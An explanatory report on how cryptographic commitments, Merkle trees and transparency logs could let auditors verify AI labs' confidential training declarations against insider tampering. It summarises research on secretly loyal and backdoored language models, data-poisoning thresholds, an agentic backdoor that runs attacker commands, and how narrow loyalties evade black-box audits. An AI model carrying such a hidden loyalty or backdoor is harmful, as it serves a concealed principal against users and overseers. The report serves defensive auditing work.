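# Cryptographic commitments and escrow for confidential declarations of AI training

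## What a lab is asked to fix in advance, and why it will not publish it

A confidential declaration of AI training is a statement by an AI lab (a company that trains large AI models) of the data, code and other inputs it uses to make a model. The lab keeps the inputs secret but makes the statement in a form that outsiders can check later. The two main tools for this are cryptographic commitments and escrow. With a cryptographic commitment, the lab publishes a short string of characters that commits it to the exact contents of a file without revealing them. With escrow, the lab gives the file, or the key to it, to a third party that may release it only under agreed conditions. Together, these tools are meant to let an outside auditor find out whether anyone inside the lab, including its leaders, has tampered with the goals that a model learns.

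An auditor working for a regulator or a large customer must determine whether a lab trained a new model as it declared. The lab will not hand over its data mix, its training code or the models that grade answers during training, because rivals would gain from seeing them. The auditor also cannot rely on the word of anyone at the lab. If someone tampered with the training, it might have been an engineer with write access to a single dataset, or the chief executive, who can give that engineer orders and assure the auditor that nothing is wrong.

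### The artifacts, and the reasons for secrecy

A declaration covers artifacts, the files that go into training or come out of it:

- A dataset, such as 60,000 sample conversations that show the model how an assistant should answer.
- A body of code, such as the filter that throws out unwanted web pages before training.
- A configuration, such as the file that sets the size of each training step, the order of the data and the random seeds.
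- A reward model, which is a second model that scores the answers of the model in training. The lab then adjusts the model toward higher scores. A reward model might, for example, give an honest "I don't know" a better mark than a confident guess.
- A set of weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model, such as the snapshot (or checkpoint) that the lab saves at the end of each week.

In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with advanced AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a much fuller record. For every step of training, it would store the weights before and after, the computed corrections, the settings, the random seeds, the error and the batch of data. They expect major storage bottlenecks and call for research into a version that scales. A declaration a lab could make today would therefore cover the inputs and some of the checkpoints.

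Labs resist disclosing far less than this. Since January 2026, developers who offer generative AI to Californians have had to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block the rule, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). According to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*, xAI objects even to disclosing the number of tokens (the word fragments in which labs count text), the types of data it has selected and the datasets' purpose. In November, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that an appeals panel was skeptical of xAI's case.

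The outcome is of limited importance to an auditor. Hattingh notes in a commentary for LawAI that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. But according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's summary sorts the data into broad groups such as public material, partners' data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. These groups are too broad for anyone to check a training run against.

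Labs also have a security reason for secrecy, which would apply even if they had no competitors. Publishing every artifact would help attackers as well as auditors. An attacker who knows how a lab filters its data can write malicious examples that pass the filter, so Banerjee and Aarne want labs to keep the filters confidential.

### Insiders and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as a system's freedom from secret or unauthorized changes that could compromise its behavior. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve someone else's interests. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage. Subversion ranges from a general political slant, through backdoors that make the model misbehave when it is given a trigger phrase, to secret loyalties. Evaluators can find a political slant by asking enough political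 questions.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody discloses this to operators, auditors or users. The paper calls that actor the principal, and its examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. Loyalties differ in breadth. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, an online summary of the same work, one model might insert a predetermined flaw when given a password, while another might look for a chance to help its principal in every conversation and choose how to do it.

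The same summary describes how, in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behavior was unintended and resulted from information the model had about its own origin. That may well be right, but outsiders had no training record to check this explanation against.

An outsider can try to tamper with a model by planting text on the public web and hoping that a lab collects it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the outsider cannot control what gets through the lab's filters. Insiders have a better option in post-training, the later stage in which a lab shapes a model's behavior with smaller and mostly private datasets. They can read the filters and write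 data that passes them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that labs vet this data less strictly than web text. An insider could also train a second, poisoned model and replace the legitimate weights with its weights. Crude edits to the weights work less well, since adding noise causes a jump in the error that the lab logs at each checkpoint.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers and rate insiders "moderately likely". Among insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Engineers lack that authority, but they handle the data and weights every day and attract less notice. Banerjee's later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, adds that senior leaders and technical leads can obtain versions of a model without its usual refusals, which would help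 them carry out an attack. Some of the people under suspicion therefore have authority over the lab's access logs and sign-off rules, so an auditor needs at least part of the evidence to be kept where they cannot alter it.

### Why testing the finished model may not be enough

There is a case for auditors questioning the finished model instead of examining its training record. Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than goals that go wrong by accident, partly because the list of plausible principals is short. He counts about 25 of high priority, plus another 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. An auditor could test the model for loyalty to each.

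Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a hope of this kind in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They took the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, and trained each further on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some of these, a user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act. In the rest, either the extreme views were missing or the politician was a different one, and the model refused. Training on the refusals made the model more selective. A 7 billion parameter version trained without them encouraged users to act in 22% of the conversations without the extreme views and 19% of those about other politicians.

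All three models acquired the loyalty. On 200 fresh conversations that met the condition, each model showed the behavior about 70% of the time. They showed it at most once in 40 conversations without the extreme views and at most once in 100 with the wrong politician. On ordinary chat, their word probabilities hardly differed from the original model's.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without access to weights or data, and varied what the auditor knew. They used five fixed techniques, such as asking the model outright or starting its answer for it, with 30 completions per technique for each model. They also ran Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with the model, 20 times for each model at each level of auditor knowledge.

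| What the auditor knows | Fixed techniques, three main models | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% detected | No clear difference from untrained models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| Also the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | No clear difference |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on technique and model | No clear difference |
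| Both the politician and the condition | Direct elicitation rather than an audit | Behavior appears in 40–50% of runs |

The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its runs, so even the last row is less reassuring than it looks. An auditor needs comparisons with untrained models to interpret a result.

Banerjee's short list of principals therefore helps less than it seems to. Given only a name, the auditor reached 17% at best, so a search has to combine names with conditions. With 25 principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 Petri runs for each pair, auditing one model would take 50,000 conversations, not counting comparison runs.

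Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into harmless ones, drew 100 at random and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate each for concern from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was 3 of 5, and at 3.125% it was 1 of 3. These counts are tiny, and the monitor missed many poisoned conversations, since a sample of 100 should contain about a dozen when 12.5% of the data is poisoned. But one correct flag is enough to start an investigation, and at the same three fractions the fixed techniques never exceeded 3.3%, even when given the politician's name.

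The experiment used models that are small by current standards. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that inspect the weights, which they think may do better, but labs keep the weights secret too. Access to the data does not guarantee success either. Banerjee and Aarne describe a poisoning technique, Phantom Transfer, that defeats an AI judge even when the judge has an exact description of how the attack works. A faithful copy of the data would still be worth having, because investigators could search it again once they had better detectors.

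### Hash, signature and commitment

The auditor wants the lab to fix its artifacts now and show them later if needed. The simplest tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash. A common choice, SHA-256, always returns 256 bits, which fit into 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on any computer, but changing a single comma gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Banerjee and Aarne propose that labs regularly compare the hash of the model they serve to customers with a reference hash, which would expose swapped weights. This method is much harder to apply during training because the weights change constantly, leaving no stable reference.

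A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The lab keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. It computes a signature from the private key and the file, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this file. Banerjee and Aarne want signed records of each checkpoint's data sources, settings and test results. The lab could not easily disown such a record, but the record could still be false, because an executive who controls the key can sign false information.

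Signatures do not hide what they sign, and a bare hash hides a file only if outsiders cannot guess its contents. Suppose a lab publishes the hash of a one-word file that states whether it trained on private chats. An outsider can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Large files have the same weakness, since anyone who suspects that the lab used a certain public dataset can hash their own copy and compare.

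A commitment closes this gap by working like a sealed envelope. In March the lab writes down the rule by which its reward model scores political answers, seals the paper in an opaque envelope and gives it to the auditor. While it is sealed, the auditor cannot read the rule and the lab cannot change it. In December the lab opens the envelope in front of the auditor, who sees which rule the lab chose in March.

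The cryptographic version replaces the envelope with a short value *c*:

*c* = Commit(*m*; *r*)

Here *m* is the artifact and *r* is a random value, the salt, which the lab keeps secret. To open the commitment, the lab reveals *m* and *r*, and the auditor repeats the computation and compares the result with *c*. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the two properties that the scheme must have:

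- Hiding: *c* reveals nothing about *m*.
- Binding: it is computationally infeasible to open the same *c* to two different artifacts, that is, to find *m* ≠ *m′* and salts *r* and *r′* such that Commit(*m*; *r*) = Commit(*m′*; *r′*).

One simple construction joins a salt of 256 random bits to the file and hashes the two together. The outsider who wants to test "yes" and "no" would now have to guess the salt as well, out of 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Binding carries over from the hash, because a second opening would require a second input with the same fingerprint. (With a Merkle tree, a way of stacking hashes, the lab can also open one item of a dataset without the rest.)

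Unlike a sealed envelope, *c* contains no copy of what was committed. If the lab deletes the dataset or loses the salt, the auditor still has the 64 characters of *c* but has nothing to compare them with.

### What a commitment leaves open

Once the lab has published *c* and kept the file and the salt, an auditor still needs answers to four questions. A lab that does well on three of them can cheat on the fourth.

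1. Were the artifacts fixed in time? A lab under suspicion could clean its dataset on Monday, commit to it on Tuesday and present it as last spring's. It could also prepare several commitments and later produce whichever one suits it.
2. Did these artifacts produce this model? Binding ties the lab to a file and does not tie the file to the computers that ran the training. An engineer can commit to one dataset and train on another.
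3. Who may look? If the suspect runs the lab, somebody else must be able to force an opening. Each additional person with that power is also one more who could leak the lab's secrets.
4. When may they look? A lab that chooses the moment can put it off forever. An auditor who may open everything at will has, from the lab's side, been given the files outright.

None of the four is about data quality, so a commitment to poisoned data is still valid. Luck and colleagues account for this in their threat model, where the attacker is the model's provider and may forge every training example. Suppose a chief executive has someone slip 2,000 poisoned conversations into the post-training data before the lab computes *c*. The commitment will hide them, bind the lab to them and open without error. But the executive can no longer take them out and pass off a clean file as the one behind *c*. If the commitment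 is ever opened, the 2,000 conversations will be in the file, and whether anyone recognizes them will depend on how good the detectors are by then.

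## Committing to datasets, code and reward models with Merkle trees

If a lab commits to one large file, it must later show either all of it or nothing. Suppose the post-training data is a single file of 60,000 conversations and the auditor wants to read 100 of them. The lab has to hand over the whole file, because nobody can recompute a hash from part of the input. The lab could instead publish a separate commitment for every item, but a dataset taken from the web has billions of documents, and at 32 bytes each the list would fill tens of gigabytes. With a Merkle tree, the lab publishes a single 32-byte value and can still open any one document.

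### Building the tree

Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, and let ‖ stand for joining two strings end to end. Each item *dᵢ*, such as a document or a conversation, gets its own salt *rᵢ*. The lab then computes two kinds of hash:

- Leaf: *hᵢ* = H(0 ‖ *rᵢ* ‖ *dᵢ*)
- Node: H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The lab makes a leaf for every item, hashes the leaves in pairs to make nodes, and keeps hashing the nodes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. It then publishes the root and the number of leaves.

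The lab derives every salt from one random 32-byte secret, the master salt *s*, by computing *rᵢ* = HMAC(*s*, *i*). HMAC is a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key. The lab therefore keeps 32 secret bytes instead of a billion separate salts, and it can reveal *r*₃ without giving away *s* or any other salt.

The 0 and the 1 at the front prevent a forgery. Without them, a node would be the hash of 64 bytes, and a dishonest lab could claim that the first 32 were a salt and the last 32 a very short document. The auditor's check would then pass for a document that was never in the dataset. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, uses the tags "leaf" and "node" in the same places and also includes each item's position in its leaf.

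Take a dataset of four conversations. In March the lab computes four leaves, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and then:

- *h*₁₂ = H(1 ‖ *h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)
- *h*₃₄ = H(1 ‖ *h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)
- root = H(1 ‖ *h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

In December the auditor asks for conversation 3. The lab sends *d*₃, its salt *r*₃ and two hashes, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The auditor then works upward:

1. Compute *h*₃ = H(0 ‖ *r*₃ ‖ *d*₃).
2. Compute *h*₃₄ = H(1 ‖ *h*₃ ‖ *h*₄).
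3. Compute H(1 ‖ *h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄) and compare it with the root from March.

If anyone has changed a word of conversation 3 since March, step 1 gives a different leaf, which leads to a different root. The lab cannot hide the change by sending a false *h*₄, because it is infeasible to find a new input to H that leads back to the old root. The tree also fixes the order of the items, since swapping conversations 3 and 4 would change the root.

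The two hashes *h*₄ and *h*₁₂ are the inclusion proof for conversation 3. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof. For 2³⁰ documents, a little over a billion, the proof has 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, and is usually smaller than the document itself. The complete tree takes about 69 GB, which the lab can store or rebuild when needed.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a pipeline in which the training program recomputes the dataset's Merkle root before loading any data and stops if it does not match the signed root. This would catch an engineer who edits the dataset after the lab has signed it off. If an executive had the edited dataset signed off again, the check would pass, and the edit would go undetected unless an outsider already held the earlier root.

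### Salts and the guessing attack

Every opening reveals hashes of items the lab did not mean to show. In the example, the auditor received *h*₄, which depends on conversation 4 and its salt. Without the salt, *h*₄ would be H(0 ‖ *d*₄), and the auditor could test guesses of conversation 4 against it, as with any bare hash.

The guesses are easy to make for web data. The bottom hash in each inclusion proof is the fingerprint of one neighboring page. A newspaper that suspects a lab of using its articles could hash its own archive and look for matches among the hashes the lab has released. The newspaper would have to reproduce the lab's copy exactly, but labs often start from public web collections, which the newspaper can download too.

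A short artifact is more exposed than a long one because an attacker without a copy can more easily guess its contents and check each guess against the committed hash. A grading prompt might read "Rate the honesty of this answer from 1 to 10." An attacker could generate ten million variations of that sentence and hash them all within minutes on an ordinary computer. Configuration files have the same problem, since a setting such as the learning rate has only a few hundred plausible values.

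The salts defeat these attacks. *Trust but Verify* (2021), which uses such trees for transport data, states that proving one item is in the tree then reveals nothing about the others. Because each salt depends on the item's position, two copies of the same page get different leaves, so outsiders cannot count repetitions. This protection lasts only as long as the master salt stays secret. Anyone who has it can regenerate every salt and test guesses about the data, so it needs to be guarded as carefully as the data itself.

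### Proving that an item is absent

An auditor may also want proof that the lab did not use something. For example, an investigator might find a file of poisoned conversations on a former employee's laptop and want to know which of the lab's past training runs included it. With an ordinary Merkle tree, the lab can prove that a run did not include the file only by opening every leaf.

The classic way to prove that an item is absent is to sort the items before building the tree. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes the proof, in which the lab opens the records immediately before and after the place where the missing item would be. If these occupy positions 41 and 42, nothing can lie between them. But the proof exposes two neighboring records, and it assumes that the tree is sorted. A dishonest lab could put the poisoned file out of order at position 9,000,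 and then truthfully show that nothing lies between positions 41 and 42.

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, propose a structure for training data that avoids both problems. It is called a zero-knowledge set, and it works as follows:

1. The lab computes a location for each item with a verifiable random function. This is like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The lab can prove to anyone with the matching public key that it computed the location correctly, and each item has only one location that passes the check.
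2. The lab places the item at that location in the tree. The digits of the location act as directions from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right.
3. The leaf holds a salted hash of the item.
4. When someone asks about an item, the lab computes its location, proves that the location is right, and then shows either the leaf that is there or the point where the path runs out.

The lab no longer gains by putting an item in the wrong place, because the auditor can see that the location does not match the item. The neighboring hashes also reveal nothing, since they are salted and their locations look random to anyone without the key. An ordinary hash would be unsafe for the locations, because outsiders could compute it themselves and the guessing attack would work again.

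Meiklejohn and colleagues measured the running time with existing code for a similar registry. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking a single answer took tens of microseconds. Larger sets did not fit in memory, but they expect disk storage to allow billions of entries. They also caution that the proofs cover only the committed set, which may differ from the data the lab trained on.

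Copyright disputes were part of the motivation, and in those the person asking has the exact text. An auditor looking for tampering seldom has it. In the laptop case the auditor does have the exact file, but the proof covers only that file.

### Why exact hashes miss near-duplicates

An insider who suspects that someone has copied his poisoned file can add a comma to each conversation in it before training. The lab can then correctly prove that the original file is absent from the dataset, but the model will still learn much the same thing. According to research cited in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), near-duplicates contribute to memorization at 0.8 times the rate of exact copies.

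Labs already face this problem when they remove duplicates from their own data. *FOLD* (2026) points out that edits, formatting changes, boilerplate and reordering change a document's bytes while leaving it nearly the same. The usual tool for finding such documents is MinHash, which cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words and keeps a small sample of the runs' hashes. If two documents share most of the sampled hashes, they probably share most of their text. *Byte-Exact Deduplication* reports that, in a set of 13,197 real chatbot prompts, exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates and MinHash flagged 31.32%.

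The same gap appears in much larger datasets. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly published model, reports that exact hashing removed 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion. Further passes for near-duplicates and repeated boilerplate removed 3 billion documents that exact hashing had missed, leaving 9.7 billion.

One way to recognize altered copies is to hash pieces instead of whole documents. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record an ordinary hash of each batch of training data and a simpler hash of every run of *L* consecutive tokens, with *L* set to 32 in their sample code. Anyone who has a fragment of at least that length can look for it in the record. This suits open research, where outsiders are meant to learn which known texts went into a model. A lab that keeps its data confidential could not publish such a record, because doing so would expose the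 data to the guessing attack. The lab could instead put the piece hashes under a salted root and open them on request. Even then, an insider could prevent any hashes from matching by changing one token in every 32.

A fuzzy comparison is harder to evade. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer keeps test questions out of its training data by dropping any document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in a test item. An auditor could search for variants of known poison in the same way, but the search needs the text itself, so it can't be run on a Merkle root. The auditor would need either access to the data or a proof about the whole dataset that keeps the data secret.

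### What hashing costs, and how two parties get the same result

Hashing is cheap compared with training. SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, which keeps only one processor core busy, so Meiklejohn and colleagues cut large files into chunks of 1 GB, hash the chunks in parallel and then hash the list of results. They timed this on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

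| Files | Size | Time to hash | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47.74 GB | 1.73 s | 28 GB/s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 262.86 GB | 167 s | 1.6 GB/s |
| Single test file | 1 TB | 800 s | 1.25 GB/s |
| Llama 3.1 405B, whole repository | 2,276 GB | 1,941 s | 1.2 GB/s |

Hashing slows sharply once the files no longer fit in memory, because the processors then wait for the disk. A faster hash function would therefore help little. Saving the 1 TB file took 4,151 seconds, and hashing it added 19% to that time. At the same speed, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, about 60 TB of text at four bytes per token, would take one such machine about 13 hours to hash. Ten machines could divide the work, since each can build its own branch of the tree.

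To get the same Merkle root from the same files, a lab and an auditor must use the same file order, hash function and chunk size. If the auditor arranges the files differently, the roots won't match and an honest lab will look dishonest. Meiklejohn and colleagues' software hashes the contents of a directory in alphabetical order by full file path. Under that rule, "part-10" comes before "part-2", so an auditor who sorts the files by number will get a different root.

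Compression causes similar trouble. The common program gzip can write a timestamp into the compressed file, so compressing the same dataset twice can give two different hashes. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a standards body for proving where media files come from, suggests recording the compressed file as an ingredient of the uncompressed one. A careful declaration would state all these rules and include them under the Merkle root, so that nobody can dispute them later.

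### Data in its order of use

The simplest declaration of a dataset has one leaf per document, but each leaf must cover any labels as well as the text. Much post-training data consists of pairs of answers with a label that marks the better one, and an insider who swaps the labels on 500 pairs reverses what a model learns from them without changing the answers. *Poisoned Acoustics* includes the label in each leaf, along with the sample's identifier and the hashes of its files. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds the source, the license and a fingerprint of the preprocessing. The fingerprint helps an auditor tell whether a strange passage was in the original web page or was introduced when the lab cleaned it.

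C2PA warns that an attacker can also poison a model by changing how the lab divides the data or the order in which the model sees it. An auditor cannot detect this from an unordered set, such as the structure for absence proofs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* derives the order from a seed, a starting number for a random number generator. The auditor runs the same generator, finds which documents belong in step 5,000 and asks for their inclusion proofs. An insider could still try thousands of seeds and keep one that gives an order he wants. The lab can prevent this by combining the seed with a number that the auditor supplies after the lab publishes the dataset's root.

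*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training by an outside provider, also fixes the training rule before the work begins, including the batch size, preprocessing and stopping rule. Liu and Sharma instead record each batch as the training program uses it. Some data can only be recorded during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during the run and learns from their scores, so most of the training text does not exist when the lab makes its declaration. The lab can commit in advance to the questions, graders and code, but must add the answers and scores as they appear.

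A lab that wants to commit to the order of its training data and also prove that certain documents are absent needs two trees over the same documents. It could cheat by leaving poisoned documents out of the tree it uses to prove absence. The auditor can test for this by picking random leaves from the ordered tree and asking for the matching entries in the other tree. As with any random sample, the chance of catching an omission depends on how many leaves the auditor checks and what share of the documents is missing.

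### Code, dependencies and configuration

An insider can also tamper with the program that reads the data. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that in October 2024 the press reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a model's training.

A commitment to only the lab's own source files would leave out much of the program. Training code calls large public libraries such as PyTorch, which depend on other libraries, and attackers have compromised some of PyTorch's direct dependencies. C2PA recommends a software bill of materials, which lists every component with its checksum. It notes that version 2.3 of the common SPDX format leaves these lists unsigned, so an attacker who swaps a library can also change its checksum to match. If the lab includes the list under the Merkle root, later changes to it will be detectable. The list should also cover the compiler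 and the system image on which the program runs, because a compromised compiler can produce a malicious program from clean source code.

Liu and Sharma instead hash the compiled update program, the exact instructions that compute each training step. The hash therefore covers whatever the libraries and compiler contributed. But these low-level instructions are much harder for an auditor to read than source code, so a lab would do well to commit to both.

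They also limit the size of this program, because data can be hidden in code. An insider could store a few hundred poisoned documents in what looks like a table of constants and have the program train on them, and the dataset's root would still be correct. Those documents would take up perhaps two megabytes, which would stand out in a program with a tight size limit.

### Reward models and graders

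For an auditor concerned with a model's goals, the reward model may be the most important artifact, since it determines which answers training encourages. A lab can hash the reward model's weights like any other model's. But when the grader is a language model, its scores also depend on its instructions, which might include a prompt and a rubric that lists what earns or loses points, and on any code that converts its written verdict into a number. Adding "deduct two points for criticism of the company" to the rubric changes what the trained model learns but leaves the hash of the weights unchanged. The declaration therefore needs leaves for the weights, prompt, rubric and code, and for the rule that combines the scores when there are several graders.

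Labs often make a reward model by training an existing model further. C2PA's guidance treats the base model and the additional dataset as the two ingredients of such a model. Some methods leave the base model unchanged and produce only a small add-on, or adapter, that doesn't work without the base model. A hash of the adapter alone is little evidence of how the reward model behaves, so the lab must declare the base model too.

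A lab may also have another firm's model score answers through an API, in which case the lab has no weights to hash. It can instead commit to the name and version of the model, the prompt, the settings, and every request and reply in order. Storing these records is easy, since ten million exchanges of 2 KB each take up 20 GB.

Such a log commits the lab to the scores it claims to have trained on, but it doesn't prove where they came from. An insider could raise the scores of answers that favor a politician and log the false scores as the grader's replies. The version name is also weak evidence, because the other firm can change the model behind it. An auditor can resend a sample of the logged requests and compare the scores, allowing for some random variation, but only while the firm still offers that model. The firm could provide stronger evidence by signing each reply together with a commitment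 to the weights that produced it, but this would make it a party to the declaration, and it has little reason to volunteer.

Once each artifact has its own root, the lab can use these roots as the leaves of a small top-level tree. Its declaration is then a single 32-byte value that covers the data, code, settings, graders and any checkpoints.

### Opening a random sample

The auditor can now ask the lab to open randomly chosen items. The auditor must choose them after the lab has fixed the root, because a lab that knew the choice beforehand could put poisoned data in items that wouldn't be opened. A public log can show the order of events.

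Suppose that *k* of the *N* items are poisoned and the auditor opens *n*. A single random draw misses the poison with probability 1 − *k*/*N*. If the draws are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ. The chance of opening at least one poisoned item is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

An auditor who never draws the same item twice does slightly better. Solving for *n* gives roughly −ln(1 − *P*) × *N*/*k*, which is about 3*N*/*k* for a 95% chance.

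How small *k* can be has to be determined by experiment. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each document began as ordinary text, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

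With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, *N*/*k* is 4 million, and the auditor needs about 12 million openings. The inclusion proofs alone come to 11.5 GB, which is manageable. But the lab would also have to show the auditor 1.2% of its dataset, and it entered the arrangement to avoid showing its data. For a collection the size of Olmo 3's (9.7 billion documents), the auditor would need 116 million openings.

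Post-training data is far easier to sample. If 250 of 60,000 conversations are poisoned, about 720 openings are enough. This is encouraging because insiders have their best opportunities in post-training. The lab could even show an auditor the complete set, if it trusted the auditor enough.

The figure of 250 may also be too pessimistic for attacks that do more than produce gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent download and run an attacker's program when it encounters a certain kind of file path. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text, and their largest model then ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. If the poisoned documents are about as long as the others, 3,000 openings would very likely reveal at least one. The attack still had some success when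 one part in 200,000 was poisoned, but the auditor would then need about 600,000 openings for the same chance of finding one.

In all these cases, the auditor must also recognize the poison, since a document poisoned before the lab committed to it opens without error. Souly and colleagues' documents end in gibberish, which is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues' more effective documents state the rule in plain technical prose. One of these, a programmer's note about a routine repair, mentions that a certain path now triggers an installation step.

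The formula can allow for this by replacing *k* with *qk*, where *q* is the fraction of poisoned documents that the auditor recognizes. In Lamerton and Roger's test, the AI monitor gave its top rating to 5 of about a dozen poisoned conversations, so *q* is about 0.4 and the auditor would have to open 30 million documents instead of 12 million. False alarms add to the difficulty. The auditor can expect about three poisoned documents among 12 million random ones, and a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would also flag about 12,000 harmless ones.

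An auditor can improve these odds by sampling unevenly. If each leaf records where its data came from, the auditor can sample more heavily from data the lab wrote or bought than from the public web. But someone at the lab records the source, so an insider can label a poisoned conversation as a web page.

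## Dating a commitment and keeping to one version

A commitment contains no date, so a lab can make one after an investigation has begun and present it as older. The lab can also make ten different commitments in advance and later open whichever suits it.

A timestamp authority prevents a lab from backdating a commitment. It is a service that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both, so anyone who trusts its clock knows that the commitment existed by then. But the lab can have ten different hashes signed and show the auditor only one of the receipts. The auditor therefore also needs a list of everything the lab has committed to, and a way to know that everyone else sees the same list.

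### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public record to which the operator can only add entries. A lab registers its declaration as follows:

1. The lab signs an entry that contains the name of the training run and the root of the declaration.
2. The log's operator checks the signature and adds the entry as the next leaf of a Merkle tree that covers every entry so far.
3. The operator signs the tree's new root and its number of entries. This signed summary is called a checkpoint.
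4. The operator sends the lab an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is under that root.

The auditor also needs to know that the operator hasn't rewritten older entries. Suppose the log had four entries in March and has eight in December:

- March: *R*₄ = H(1 ‖ *h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)
- December: *R*₈ = H(1 ‖ *R*₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₈)

An auditor who kept *R*₄ asks the operator for *h*₅₋₈, which serves as a consistency proof, then hashes the two together and compares the result with *R*₈. If the operator has changed or removed any of the first four entries, they cannot feasibly find a value of *h*₅₋₈ that makes the check pass. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but even for a billion entries the proof has only about 30 hashes.

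A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, showing one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. Each tree would pass every consistency check. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) calls this equivocation. The auditor and the regulator can discover it only by comparing what they have seen.

Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent organization that remembers the last checkpoint it saw, requires a consistency proof for the next one and countersigns only if the proof is correct. Suppose the auditor and the regulator accept only checkpoints countersigned by three of five named witnesses. An operator with two trees needs three countersignatures for each, and any two groups of three out of five share a member. The operator therefore can't get both trees accepted unless at least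 one witness signs two conflicting histories. The witnesses handle only hashes, so they learn nothing about the lab's data.

### Certificate Transparency and Rekor

The best-known system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, covers the certificates that browsers use to tell a real website from an impostor. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace it to a 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates. Issuers now enter certificates in public logs, where website owners, who are best able to recognize false ones, can look for any they never requested. This makes false certificates easier to detect but doesn't prevent them. Nobody can check an AI lab's log in the same way, because nobody can tell from a root whether the data behind it is clean. The log can establish only when the lab committed and how many times.

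Rekor is the log of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software that began after the 2020 attack on the software firm SolarWinds. A developer proves who they are by logging in to an account, for example with Google, and receives a certificate that typically lasts ten minutes. The developer signs the software's hash with a temporary key, sends the signature to Rekor and never needs the key again. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' tests on AI models, signing and logging added about half a second to the hashing time. Checking the result added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time and needed no connection to the log.

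The current version, which Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced in October 2025, differs from the first in ways that matter for declarations:

- Rekor no longer returns a signed time. The user's software gets one from a separate timestamp authority, and without it a lab can prove the order of its entries but not their dates.
- Sigstore periodically starts a new log and freezes the old one. It advises users to store the inclusion proof with the artifact. The auditor should keep a copy too, in case the lab loses an awkward one.
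- Sigstore has removed the search index. To find all of a lab's entries, the auditor has to run monitoring software that reads the log.

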